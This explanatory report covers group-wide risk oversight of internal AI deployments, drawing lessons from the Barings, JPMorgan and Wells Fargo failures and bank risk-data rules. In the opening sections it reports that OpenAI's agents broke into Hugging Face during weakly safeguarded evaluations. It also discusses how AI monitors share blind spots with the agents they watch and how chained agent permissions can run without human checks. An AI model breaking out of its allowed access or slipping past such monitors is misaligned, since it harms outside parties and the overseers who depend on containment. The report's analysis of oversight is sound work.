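# Group-wide risk oversight of internal units at AI developers

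## What group-wide oversight has to cover inside an AI developer

Group-wide risk oversight means managing risk across a whole enterprise, including its parent company, subsidiaries and affiliates. Bank supervisors developed much of the practice, including rules on how quickly a bank must be able to add up its exposures from every desk and branch. AI developers now face a similar problem. Their internal units, which are the research, evaluation and infrastructure teams that serve the company itself, use the newest models before any customer sees them. These teams run their work on the same machines, so one fault can affect several of them at once.

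### What internal units do

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the tasks for which developers use models internally: AI research and development, machine learning engineering, training data generation, model evaluation, alignment and safety research, and maintenance of the infrastructure that supports this work. The paper calls these tasks privileged because they shape the developer's own research and systems.

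Agents now do much of this work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, collects the developers' own figures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The two measures are hard to compare, but both indicate that an internal unit consists of some people and a much larger amount of agent activity.

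Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" because it leaves out models that customers can buy but that also do sensitive work inside the company. The broader definition seems better for oversight and is the one used here: internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for practical work or research, whether or not it ever releases the model. Under the narrow definition, oversight would stop covering a model on the day of its release, even though the model would keep all its permissions inside the company.

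### How internal deployment differs from release

Developers often use their most advanced AI systems internally before releasing them (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, as Stix and colleagues record, and finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before making it available outside the company. The developer knows least about a model during these early months, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to find some safety problems only after a failure in daily use.

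Internal versions may also run with fewer safeguards. A released model normally refuses harmful requests and sits behind content filters. Researchers often use "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, because a model that refuses is hard to test and less useful in some research. In 2025 Stix and colleagues said their account of weaker internal safeguards was partly speculation because outside evidence was lacking. OpenAI has since published some first-hand evidence about testing. In July 2026 its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a host of AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company ran the cybersecurity evaluations involved without the level of safeguards on its released systems. This does not show how developers protect ordinary internal coding or research work.

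Internal systems also have wider permissions. Outside customers reach a model through a metered interface that logs each request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how an internal system can be given read access to private code, write access to experimental code, the ability to launch training runs, and connections to other internal AI systems. Employees with the right access can change the system's standing instructions or its links to other tools. The system may also change from week to week, with no release date to prompt a new assessment.

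The last difference is in how problems come to light. When a released product misbehaves, customers complain, researchers publish and journalists call. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. The same gap affects the company's own leadership. A central team that relies on user complaints to detect problems can't do so for a model that only forty colleagues use, and those colleagues may have good reasons to work around an annoyance without reporting it.

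None of this makes internal use improper. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* says that testing unreleased products in-house is normal in every industry and rarely hurts anyone outside the company. The developer knows its users by name and can withdraw a model without breaking a customer's contract. These advantages depend on the model's effects staying inside the company and on someone being in a position to act on that knowledge and withdraw the model.

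### What teams share when they share compute

The compute that teams at a developer share typically includes clusters, software that allocates jobs to machines, stores of code and data, and the credentials for accessing all of these. It also includes background services that few researchers think about, such as the one that supplies software packages to running jobs. Stix and colleagues note that developers give employees access to very large clusters for training and running models, and reason that AI systems that help train their successors will probably get access to large amounts of compute too.

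Sharing infrastructure makes sense because processors are scarce and one well-run service is usually safer than ten improvised by separate teams. But it also creates dependence that an organisation chart doesn't show. Two teams with different managers and unrelated projects may look separate to a risk committee even though their jobs pass through the same service every hour. At OpenAI, separate training and evaluation runs used one internal package service in the months before the Hugging Face break-in.

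### The central safety function and the three lines

The central safety function consists of the people outside the units who assess, limit and report risk for the whole developer. Their job titles vary. Pistillo and colleagues name responsible scaling officers (the executives in charge of a developer's safety policy), chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees as those who still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop.

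Organizations usually divide such duties using the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line runs the work and is responsible for its risks. The second line provides expertise and monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit, the third line, checks both and answers to the board. The IIA counts "back office" activities as first-line work, so a research or infrastructure team is as responsible for its risks as a sales team is, even though it has no customers. The IIA also warns that the second line is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting lines, because its advice informs management decisions.

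The IIA's revised statement, published on 8 July 2026 according to its page of *Statements of Position*, keeps this structure. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, describes the second line as close enough to the first to support it and separate enough to spot patterns and emerging risks. The risk-management writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, objects that the new definition is so wide that it no longer shows who belongs in which line. An information security team, for instance, operates controls and also reviews other people's. His objection applies with some force to AI developers. An evaluation team checks a model's risk on behalf of everyone else, but to do so it runs the model at full strength with safeguards reduced. The team's work therefore creates risk as well as assurance, and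 if a company places the team only in the second line, there may be nobody to challenge it.

On the third line, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that external assessors' checks currently do not cover most of the risks of internal use before release.

Risk appetite is the amount and kinds of risk that a board has decided the enterprise may take. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, defined it in 2013 to cover both the aggregate level and the types of risk. Marks, who quotes this definition, thinks the concept is flawed but accepts that many firms have to work with it. FSB principles from the same year call for a written statement of appetite, risk limits, and defined roles for the board and senior management. An AI developer might use its appetite statement to specify which internal experiments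 may run with safeguards off, and how many at a time.

Risk culture means the shared norms that determine whether staff notice, report and act on risk. Supervisors treat it as closely related to risk appetite, and FSB (2013) published its final principles on appetite and its draft guidance on culture on the same day. The two are connected in practice because a risk limit works only if an engineer who sees it breached believes that reporting the breach is part of the job and won't count against the team.

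### Why aggregate risk is more than the sum of unit reports

Even if every unit reports honestly and on time, the centre can miss the risk to the whole company.

One thing group-wide oversight has to cover is common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards or units because they depend on the same thing. The effect is largest where a company relies on layers of protection. Two monitors that each miss one harmful action in ten will both miss the same action one time in a hundred if their misses are unrelated. If they have the same blind spot, they will both miss it one time in ten, so the second monitor adds nothing. Pistillo and colleagues raise this concern about AI monitors, which may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

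Permissions that are modest on their own can also combine. Suppose agents in a data team may edit the script that filters training data, agents in a training team may launch runs on the filtered data, and agents in an evaluation team may summarise the results. Each manager had a sensible reason to grant the permission, but together the permissions form a chain from data to training to assessment that can run without human involvement. Kwon and Casper argue that where AI systems can call one another, alter shared code and start training runs, no single checkpoint captures the ["compound risk"]. Each team could pass its own audit without anyone having examined the whole chain.

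Group-wide oversight also has to cover small incidents that mean little on their own. When a team finds that a job reached a forbidden address, it looks like a misconfiguration, so the team fixes it and moves on. Five such events in five teams in a month could point to a larger problem, but only someone who knows about all five would notice. OpenAI has acknowledged a failure of this general kind, in which one team saw warning signs in late May 2026 whose significance was not apparent to the leaders handling the response in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes the company's concession that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

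This is harder than it looks in hindsight. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues gathered, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. The centre would miss the pattern if units reported every oddity, just as it would if they reported none. It needs a way to group events from different units by what they have in common, so the units have to record them in comparable terms.

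### Ten teams and one service: an invented example

In an example with made-up numbers, a developer has ten teams that run models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to limit what a model can reach. Each team has a 1% chance per quarter of a containment failure, meaning that a model gets out of its sandbox.

In one version of the company, the ten sandboxes have nothing in common, so their failures are independent. The chance that no team fails in a quarter is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 9.6%. The chance that all ten fail in the same quarter is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

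In the other version, all ten sandboxes depend entirely on one shared service, which has a 1% chance of failing. If it fails, every team's sandbox fails, so the chance that at least one fails and the chance that all ten fail are both 1%.

| Per quarter, unless stated | Independent sandboxes | One shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given team fails | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of team failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
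| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance of two or more failures | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |
| Chance of three years with no failure | 30% | 89% |

In both companies, the central safety function receives the same ten reports, each giving a 1% chance of failure. The expected number of failures is also the same, because expected numbers add up the same way whether or not the events depend on each other. Checking the ten figures more carefully therefore can't distinguish the two companies. The safety function also needs to know which service each sandbox relies on, and only an infrastructure team that nobody asked for a report may have that information.

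A clean record is also mild evidence for the shared service, the arrangement in which everything can fail on the same day. Three years without a failure are about three times as likely in the company with the shared service as in the one without it. Someone who began by thinking the two arrangements equally probable should therefore put the odds at about three to one in favour of the shared service.

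The shared service causes trouble far less often, and it may be the better choice for failures that stay small and separate. The argument against it is that ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the harm of one, because no unaffected team is left to help and a small response staff has to deal with all of them together. A board that believes this has to write its risk appetite in terms of joint failures, because both companies would meet a limit on the expected number of incidents, and a limit on the chance of any incident would favour the shared service.

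Real companies fall somewhere between the two versions, but even a little sharing greatly raises the chance of all ten teams failing together. If only a tenth of each team's risk came from the common service, that chance would be about 0.1% a quarter, which is a tenth of the fully shared figure but a hundred million billion times the independent one.

### Three questions

The history that follows, from bank failures in the 1990s to the AI incidents of 2026, keeps returning to the same three questions.

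1. Do controls reach the unit? A safety policy may govern releases and have nothing in it about research use. Monitoring may cover the main internal platform and leave out a smaller one.
2. Does information reach the centre? This includes near misses and shared dependencies as well as losses, and it has to arrive in a form that somebody can combine while there is still time to act.
3. Can the centre stop the work? That takes the authority to halt a unit's project against the unit's wishes, and a technical means of doing so that works faster than the agents do.

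## Bank failures that began in internal units, 1995 to 2012

Official inquiries into two bank losses are relevant to all three questions. Barings collapsed in 1995 because of losses at its Singapore futures office, which managers believed was doing low-risk business. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion in the office that invested its excess deposits. JPMorgan is the more useful case because it had a good reputation for managing risk, but its ordinary controls did not fully cover that office.

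### Barings, 1995

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader of its Singapore futures subsidiary, had permission to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. A trader doing this buys on one exchange and sells on the other, so gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market should cancel out. Leeson instead bet on the direction of Japanese markets and hid the losses in a secret account.

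Leeson could do so because he also ran the back office, which records trades and settles payments. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the British official inquiry, lists this lack of separation between trading and the back office among the main failings. Barings' internal auditors had noticed it in August 1994 and recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but management did not carry this out.

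The money to cover the losses came mainly from London. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, explained to Parliament how this happened (Hansard, 1995). Head office advanced the funds without independently checking the requests or reconciling them with any known trading position. Managers generally believed they were lending to clients, but never asked why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against client collateral of about £31 million. The credit committee never formally reviewed the advances. Just before the collapse, the funding had reached twice the whole group's capital.

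Barings' managers should also have questioned the profits Leeson reported. At one point they acknowledged that his supposedly low-risk trades produced over 60% of the revenue of their worldwide derivatives business. Low-risk trading rarely earns that much, but they took the profits as a sign of success.

London had some information about the Singapore trades. Two investigators for the Singapore government, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, found that Baring Securities, the group's securities company, received daily details of the exchanges' demands for cash on the trades, according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. From November 1994, staff in London held meetings about Singapore because they weren't getting detailed enough answers. The group treasurer suggested a visit then, but according to The Independent it did not take place, and in January he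 was still pressing for one. Part of the explanation is that Leeson nominally reported through several management lines, and Clarke said that no one at Barings had accepted responsibility for his activities for the whole of 1994.

Barings might have survived if it had found the losses at the end of 1994, when they totalled over £200 million against group capital of about £350 million. By 27 February 1995 they had reached £827 million, or £927 million with the cost of closing the positions. About a quarter of the eventual gross loss came on a single day. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that supervisors could not rely on statistical returns for early warning of such losses and had to examine how a bank measured and managed its risk.

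### What supervisors found when they compared firms in 2008

One could blame the collapse of Barings on its dishonest trader. The losses of 2007 are harder to blame on a dishonest employee, because large firms lost heavily on business that their own management had approved.

Seven supervisory agencies from five countries, working as the Senior Supervisors Group, sent a questionnaire to eleven large banks and securities firms and met their senior managers in November 2007. The group's report, *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), traces most of the losses to collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) backed by risky American mortgages. A CDO pools debts and sells claims on them in ranked layers. Several firms had kept large amounts of the "super-senior" layer, which loses money only after the layers below it have absorbed their losses. Some of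 these firms had a larger total exposure than they had realised.

The firms that did better had usually shared information across their businesses. Some used information about defaults from their consumer lending businesses to decide how much mortgage risk the CDO business should hold. In other firms, managers in one business saw that lending standards were slipping, but managers elsewhere had not heard this and kept buying the loans.

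Pooling information gave firms time to act. At some firms, concerns reached the chief executive and chief risk officer as early as the summer of 2006, which left up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still cheap. At others, the discussion reached that level only in 2007, when acting was already difficult. The supervisors found that layers of management sometimes delayed or distorted information on its way up, and that some firms removed layers during the crisis so senior managers could get information more directly.

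Senior managers at better-performing firms also drew up a firm-wide plan to reduce exposures, rather than assuming that sensible decisions by each business would add up to a sensible position for the firm. Some of these firms charged each business for the emergency funding it might need from the common pool in a crisis. In several firms the treasury, which manages funding for the whole firm, linked businesses that otherwise shared little.

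Risk staff at the firms that avoided large losses had independence and authority, and also dealt directly with senior business managers. At the firms in trouble, risk staff had less contact with the people running the businesses, but none of the firms that the supervisors visited cited independence as a problem. This complicates the usual advice to make risk staff independent.

This evidence is only suggestive. The supervisors knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' practices, and this could have influenced their judgments. They also finished their work before the crisis ended. Some firms had recognised the risks and accepted them, so better information alone would not have protected every firm. Even so, the differences in timing are hard to attribute to hindsight, because they concern when particular managers raised the subject.

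### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan came through the 2008 crisis in better condition than most of its rivals. In 2012 it suffered a large loss in its Chief Investment Office (CIO), a unit that served only the bank itself.

The bank took in more deposits than it lent, and the CIO invested the surplus, about $350 billion. Financial Advisor describes the CIO's job as managing excess cash while minimising risk. A small group of CIO traders in London ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. The bank presented the portfolio as a hedge that would gain value when borrowers got into trouble and the bank's other assets lost value.

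Most of the detail comes from a JPMorgan task force report, published in January 2013, and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published that March. The title refers to Bruno Iksil, whom other traders called the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. According to the subcommittee, the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. Net size is the face value of the contracts after subtracting opposite positions, not the amount the bank stood to lose.

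The CIO had its own risk managers, including Peter Weiland, its former head of market risk, who is on the witness list for the US Senate (2013) hearing. But it did not get a dedicated chief risk officer until early 2012, so the new officer was learning the job while the traders were building the positions. The bank-wide chief risk officer, John Hogan, had also started in January, and the task force accepted that he hadn't had time to make sure the CIO's risk organisation was working.

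The task force found that this organisation had long had too few people and that some of them lacked the necessary skills. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and nobody from outside the office attended regularly. Some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough of the business to question the trading or take their concerns to the central risk function. The finance staff had a similar weakness. The magazine CFO notes that the office's finance chief reported to the bank's finance chief only through a secondary, or "dotted line", relationship.

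JPMorgan acknowledged in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from 13 July, that scrutiny of its Chief Investment Office had not kept pace with the office's activities.

**The new model.** The main risk figure was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a set of positions could lose over a fixed period at a chosen level of confidence. A one-day 95% VaR of $100 million means that, under the model, the loss should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure how large the losses on those days might be.

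In mid-January 2012 the portfolio helped push the whole bank's VaR above its limit of $125 million for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. Meanwhile the CIO was preparing a new VaR model, and its staff pressed the bank's model reviewers to approve it. The CIO began using the model at the end of the month. According to the subcommittee, it halved the office's VaR, from $132 million to $66 million. The breach ended although the traders had not reduced the portfolio, and they kept adding to it.

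The new model contained mistakes. Staff ran it through spreadsheets, copying data in by hand, and one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved the result, and a rise from 4 to 6 came out as 20% instead of 40%. The task force thought this had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility, which lowered the VaR. IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* reports that Michael Cavanagh, the executive who led the task force, blamed "sloppy implementation" of a model meant to be more accurate.

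The error may not explain the whole fall, because the two models also differed in design. In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

VaR was one of several warnings. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and the end of April. One limit covered losses from small changes in credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. By mid-April the office had exceeded it by more than 1,000%. Staff argued that the measure was misleading and discussed replacing it. By another measure, calculated in early 2012, the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Weiland dismissed the figure as garbage. The actual loss was close to it, although this may be partly luck, since the figure was an estimate of losses in a bad year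 and not a forecast.

Trading continued despite these breaches. Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, ordered the traders to stop in late March, but by then the portfolio was too large to sell quickly without moving prices against the bank.

### Who knew about the losses, and when

Press reports on 6 April 2012 drew public attention to the trades. A week later Dimon dismissed the coverage on a call with analysts as "a complete tempest in a teapot". On 10 May JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. According to a later order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, the bank also stated in its quarterly report, filed that day, that its disclosure controls were effective. In July the bank restated its first-quarter results because it no longer trusted the traders' valuations of their own positions.

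The final loss was about $6.2 billion. Dawn reported that subcommittee sources said the loss appeared to be larger, but they couldn't determine the exact amount. The bank still made a record profit that year, whereas Barings had lost more than twice its capital.

The bank's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), knew less than it should have. The subcommittee found that the CIO told the OCC in late January that it planned to shrink the portfolio, shortly before enlarging it. JPMorgan also left CIO performance data out of some of its regular reports to the agency. The OCC learned how serious the position was from the April press coverage. But it had also failed to follow up on reports it did receive, which showed that the CIO was breaching its limits.

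The task force and the subcommittee largely agree on the trades and the numbers. They differ most over senior management. The task force emphasised that the CIO had failed to escalate the problem and concluded, as quoted in CFO, that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". The subcommittee, according to Dawn's summary, said that senior managers had heard about the bad trades for months and did little to restrain them.

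Both accounts can be partly right, because people passed on only some kinds of information. Managers outside the office received notices of limit breaches, and Dimon approved one limit increase. The traders' doubts about their strategy were less likely to reach those managers. A senior manager could therefore have known that the CIO was over its limits without knowing that the traders had lost confidence in their trades. That would excuse part of the ignorance, but managers receive breach notices so that they can ask for the information they lack.

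The investigators also disagreed about the model and the portfolio's purpose. The task force attributed the low VaR figure mainly to poor development, review and operation of the model, although it acknowledged the pressure for quick approval. The subcommittee put more weight on the incentive to produce a lower figure, which gave the traders room to take more risk. The task force accepted that the portfolio had begun as protection against a credit downturn, but the subcommittee found too little documentation to support calling the 2012 trades a hedge.

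There are reasons to prefer the subcommittee's account of senior management. Cavanagh was a senior JPMorgan executive, and the task force relied heavily on the traders' recollections, which it could not fully verify. The journalist Stephen Gandel (2013) points out in *JPMorgan's London Whale review* that the task force's views on Dimon matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached about himself. The task force is still a valuable source on the weaknesses of the risk staff and the model, since the bank gained nothing by exaggerating them.

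### How the units escaped control

A unit can face looser controls because of its stated purpose. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office looked like a careful investor of spare cash, and its limits applied to the office as a whole, with none on the size of the Synthetic Credit Portfolio. The task force thought the lack of more specific limits had helped the trades grow. Regulators can make the same mistake. According to Hansard, in 1993 the Bank of England gave Barings an "informal concession" from the usual duty to give advance notice of exposures above 25% of capital. The Bank took almost two years to reimpose the limit, and the inquiry could not determine whether this delay contributed to the collapse. A research team at an AI developer could get a similar exemption from controls written for products.

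Risk staff can also come to depend on the unit they check, and some of the CIO's second-line staff did not feel able to challenge the traders. Moving them to a distant head office would not be enough, because they also need to know what the traders are doing, as the 2008 comparison shows. It seems better for risk staff to work close to the unit while someone outside it decides their pay and promotion and responds when they raise concerns.

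Changing a limit after a breach is sometimes justified. The old VaR model might have been too cautious, and banks need to be able to correct bad measures. But it matters when the change is made and who makes it. At JPMorgan, the unit in breach had produced the new model, and the analyst who developed it reported to the traders. It would have been safer to keep calculating the old figure alongside the new one and hold the positions steady until an outsider had explained why the same trades could look half as risky at the end of January.

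Netting can hide exposure even when every figure is correct. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a unit has bought $100 billion of contracts and sold $95 billion of similar ones. Its net position is $5 billion, so a 1% fall in all the contracts costs it $50 million. If the contracts it bought fall by 1% and the ones it sold do not move, it loses $1 billion, twenty times as much. The net figure is useful only while the two sides move together. Barings' managers accepted very large positions in Singapore because they believed that matching trades in Osaka offset them. The Senior Supervisors Group found that managers at the better-performing firms used many measures of the same exposure, sometimes including both gross and net amounts. Gross figures overstate the risk of a real hedge, but they would have prompted someone in London to ask where Leeson's offsetting trades were.

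## Group risk rules for banks and their results, 2013 to 2026

After the 2008 crisis, supervisors turned the practices of the better-run firms into written expectations for every large bank. They asked banks to add up their risks across the group, divide one risk appetite among their units, and charge each unit for the shared resources it used. Few large banks have fully met the standard for adding up risk. Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse each had a central risk function that did not stop a serious failure at the bank.

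### Adding up risk across the group

The main text on group risk rules for banks is *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), usually known as BCBS 239, from the Basel Committee, where national bank supervisors agree common standards. The Committee had found that during the global financial crisis many banks could not quickly work out their total exposure to a borrower or market, because their computer systems did not combine data well across business lines and subsidiaries. It wrote eleven principles for banks and three for supervisors, and gave the largest international banks until January 2016 to comply.

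The governance principle requires the board to approve the bank's framework for collecting and reporting risk data. Senior managers must know what the totals leave out, such as a subsidiary whose figures nobody collects, and the board must know about such gaps in the reports it receives. A group's division into companies must not prevent it from totaling its risk data.

The Committee wants banks to keep risk data accurate with controls as strong as those on accounting data, and to automate most of the adding up. Banks may still use spreadsheets with safeguards. This was timely, as JPMorgan's report on its own hand-copied spreadsheets came out the same month. Banks also need a shared "dictionary" of terms, so that two units reporting an exposure mean the same thing.

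Completeness means capturing all material risks, including commitments that do not yet appear on the balance sheet. The Committee does not require a bank to express every risk in the same unit.

The standard does not set a fixed number of hours for timeliness. The deadline depends on how fast a risk can change, and in a crisis a bank may need data on some positions within the same day. Adaptability means being able to answer questions that the regular reports were not designed to cover.

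For example, a bank's traders might hear at ten in the morning that a steelmaker is close to bankruptcy, and the chief risk officer would want to know by early afternoon how much the whole group could lose.

| Unit | What it holds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate lending | Loans to the steelmaker | $400 million |
| Corporate lending | Credit line the steelmaker can still draw | $200 million |
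| Trading | The steelmaker's bonds | $150 million |
| Derivatives | Money the steelmaker owes on contracts | $90 million |
| Foreign subsidiary | Loan to a company the steelmaker owns | $60 million |
| Treasury | The steelmaker's bonds, held as a reserve | $50 million |
| Group | Total | $950 million |

Suppose the group's limit for any one borrower is $800 million and every unit is within its own limit. If the bank leaves out the unused credit line and doesn't recognise the foreign borrower as part of the same company, it reports $690 million and concludes that it is within the limit. If it asks only the units that deal with customers, it misses the treasury's bonds. The derivatives figure may also be from last night, and a fall in steel prices could have changed it since. By the afternoon the chief risk officer may ask about the group's exposure to every steelmaker in the country, which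 would require a new search across all the units.

The Basel Committee says supervisors may test whether a bank can produce information on a particular risk at short notice. If a bank's data are poor, supervisors can demand an outside review, require more capital, or limit the bank's risks or growth. They can also require a bank to show that it can add up the risks of a new business before entering it.

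### From the board's appetite to a unit's limits

A group-wide risk total is useful only if there is a limit to compare it with. The FSB's 2013 principles on risk appetite define risk capacity as the most risk a firm could bear before breaching its capital requirements or its obligations to customers. The board sets the firm's risk appetite below that capacity, and management turns the appetite into limits for each business line and, where relevant, each legal entity. The head of each unit must keep within its limits and report breaches promptly, while the chief risk officer independently monitors the unit's risk against them.

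Dividing a group's risk appetite among its units is hard because their losses may or may not coincide. Suppose a board is willing to lose $2 billion in a severe recession. Management gives lending a loss limit of $900 million, trading $700 million, treasury $400 million and payments $300 million. The limits add up to $2.3 billion, which may be reasonable if the units are unlikely to have their worst year together. But if one shock hits all four, every unit can stay within its limit while the group exceeds its appetite by $300 million. Smaller limits would fix this but would leave capacity unused in most years. The FSB also asks for limits on concentrations across the whole firm, which would catch some of these cases if management knows what the units have in common.

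The parent company's board is responsible for the group's overall result, including losses that arise in other group companies. Under the Basel Committee's 2015 principles on corporate governance, it has to understand the group's structure and material risks, check that information passes between the companies, and have the means to monitor whether subsidiaries comply. A subsidiary's board keeps its own legal duties, so the parent cannot simply take over its decisions.

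In 2014 the FSB also gave supervisors four indicators for judging a firm's risk culture. Tone from the top concerns whether leaders follow the values they announce. Accountability covers whether staff know which risks they own, how to escalate a problem and what happens to people who ignore the rules. Effective communication and challenge means people can disagree with a decision and risk staff have enough standing to be heard. Incentives include promotion as well as pay.

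The FSB warned supervisors against using the indicators as a checklist and asked them to consider all four together. This makes sense, because a bank can have an excellent escalation policy that staff don't use because they saw a colleague suffer for using it. Considering the indicators together also makes culture difficult to measure, and two supervisors could reasonably reach different views of the same bank.

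### Model inventories and their present status

Banks use mathematical models to price loans, estimate losses and set limits, so a faulty model can cause errors in several units at once. In their 2011 guidance SR 11-7, US regulators told banks to put someone in charge of a firm-wide inventory of models, even if each business kept its own list.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change to the national banks it supervises the same day. The new guidance describes an inventory as "common industry practice". It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion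 in assets.

In its new guidance, the Federal Reserve advises banks to assess models together as well as individually, because models may feed into one another or rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. These links can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one fault affects several models. To reveal them, an inventory must record what each model depends on, not just its name and owner.

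The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly, so banks have to decide for themselves how to govern them. According to KPMG (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public for information on AI models, including these types. For now, US banks have detailed advice on listing a conventional credit model, but this guidance doesn't cover how to list an agent that can act on several systems.

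### Charging units for what they use

Banks also try to charge units for the risks they create. The treasury lends to the other units at an internal price, a practice called funds transfer pricing. If the price is too low, a unit can report profits that come from the rest of the bank. UBS told its shareholders in 2008 that its investment bank had been able to borrow internally on better terms than the market offered, which encouraged it to build up large holdings with thin margins.

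Suppose a trading unit holds $10 billion of bonds that pay 5% a year. The treasury charges it the overnight rate of 4.7%, so it earns $30 million a year. But the bonds are hard to sell, so the bank should fund them with three-year borrowing at 4.9%, which cuts the profit to $10 million. Keeping a cash reserve in case lenders withdraw costs another $5 million. If the bonds also tie up $200 million of shareholders' capital and the bank charges the unit 10% a year for it, that costs another $20 million, leaving the unit with a loss of $15 million.

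In 2008, the Basel Committee asked banks to include the cost of liquidity (ready access to cash) in their internal prices. US supervisors issued guidance in 2016 asking the largest banks to allocate funding costs and liquidity risks to the businesses that cause them. Some of the better-performing firms in the 2008 comparison were already doing this.

Charging a unit for the risk it takes gives it a reason to take less without waiting for the risk function to object. However, charges depend on the central function measuring the risk correctly, and a unit with a profitable idea may pay and carry on. Charges are therefore a poor substitute for limits where the harm would be very large or fall mainly on people outside the bank.

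### How many banks comply

Few large banks met the January 2016 deadline for complying with BCBS 239. A progress report described by Investment Executive found one fully compliant and another expected to comply shortly. The Basel Committee called the overall level of compliance "unsatisfactory".

The Basel Committee's latest progress report, *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), covers 31 of the world's largest banks. By the 2022 assessment, nearly seven years after the deadline, the number that complied with every principle had risen to two (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). In its press release, the Basel Committee (2023) said that every bank had more work to do to reach or maintain full compliance.

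Two of the 31 banks met all eleven principles. That count may make banks look somewhat worse than they are, because a bank that narrowly misses one principle counts the same as a bank that misses all eleven. If each bank had an independent 78% chance of meeting each principle, only about two in 31 would meet all eleven. The real chances are surely not independent, since a bank with bad systems will tend to fail several principles together, but two full passes are still compatible with a good deal of partial progress. The report also records notable improvements.

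Even so, the results are poor for ten years of supervision. The Committee foresaw part of the reason in 2013, when it warned that banks might slow their work as memories of the crisis faded, because new systems cost money immediately but bring benefits only over the long term. Many large banks had also grown by buying other banks, each with its own customer records and computer systems, and a bank has to keep operating while it replaces incompatible records.

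It is less clear how much harm the shortfall has done. The Committee does not name the two compliant banks, and two would be too few to show whether compliance prevents losses. The Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse cases give more detail about how a central function fails, but they were chosen because they went badly, so they can't show how often this happens.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's branch staff opened accounts for customers without their permission to meet sales targets. The bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised. US authorities and the city of Los Angeles announced penalties of $185 million in September 2016.

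The bank's independent directors published an investigation in April 2017. They traced much of the trouble to a decentralised structure in which senior managers told business heads to run their divisions as if they owned them. The retail division's risk officer reported mainly to the head of that division. The bank's chief risk officer had limited authority over her and often had to rely on persuasion. Other central departments also deferred to the business.

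Information about the sales practices was held in several places. The human resources department had many records of misconduct cases, but the directors found that it had no way to combine them to show the pattern. The legal department dealt with cases as they arose. In May 2015, managers gave the board's risk committee the impression that the bank had dismissed about 230 employees over sales practices. The directors did not learn that the number was about 5,300 until the authorities announced the settlements.

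This was a failure to aggregate information that banks rarely think of as risk data. BCBS 239 covers operational risk, but a bank could have totalled its loans perfectly every day and still missed thousands of dismissals for the same offence. The central function also had no power to make the division change its sales targets, so better figures would have helped only if someone above the division had been willing to act on them.

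The Federal Reserve responded in February 2018 by barring Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve lifted this cap in June 2025.

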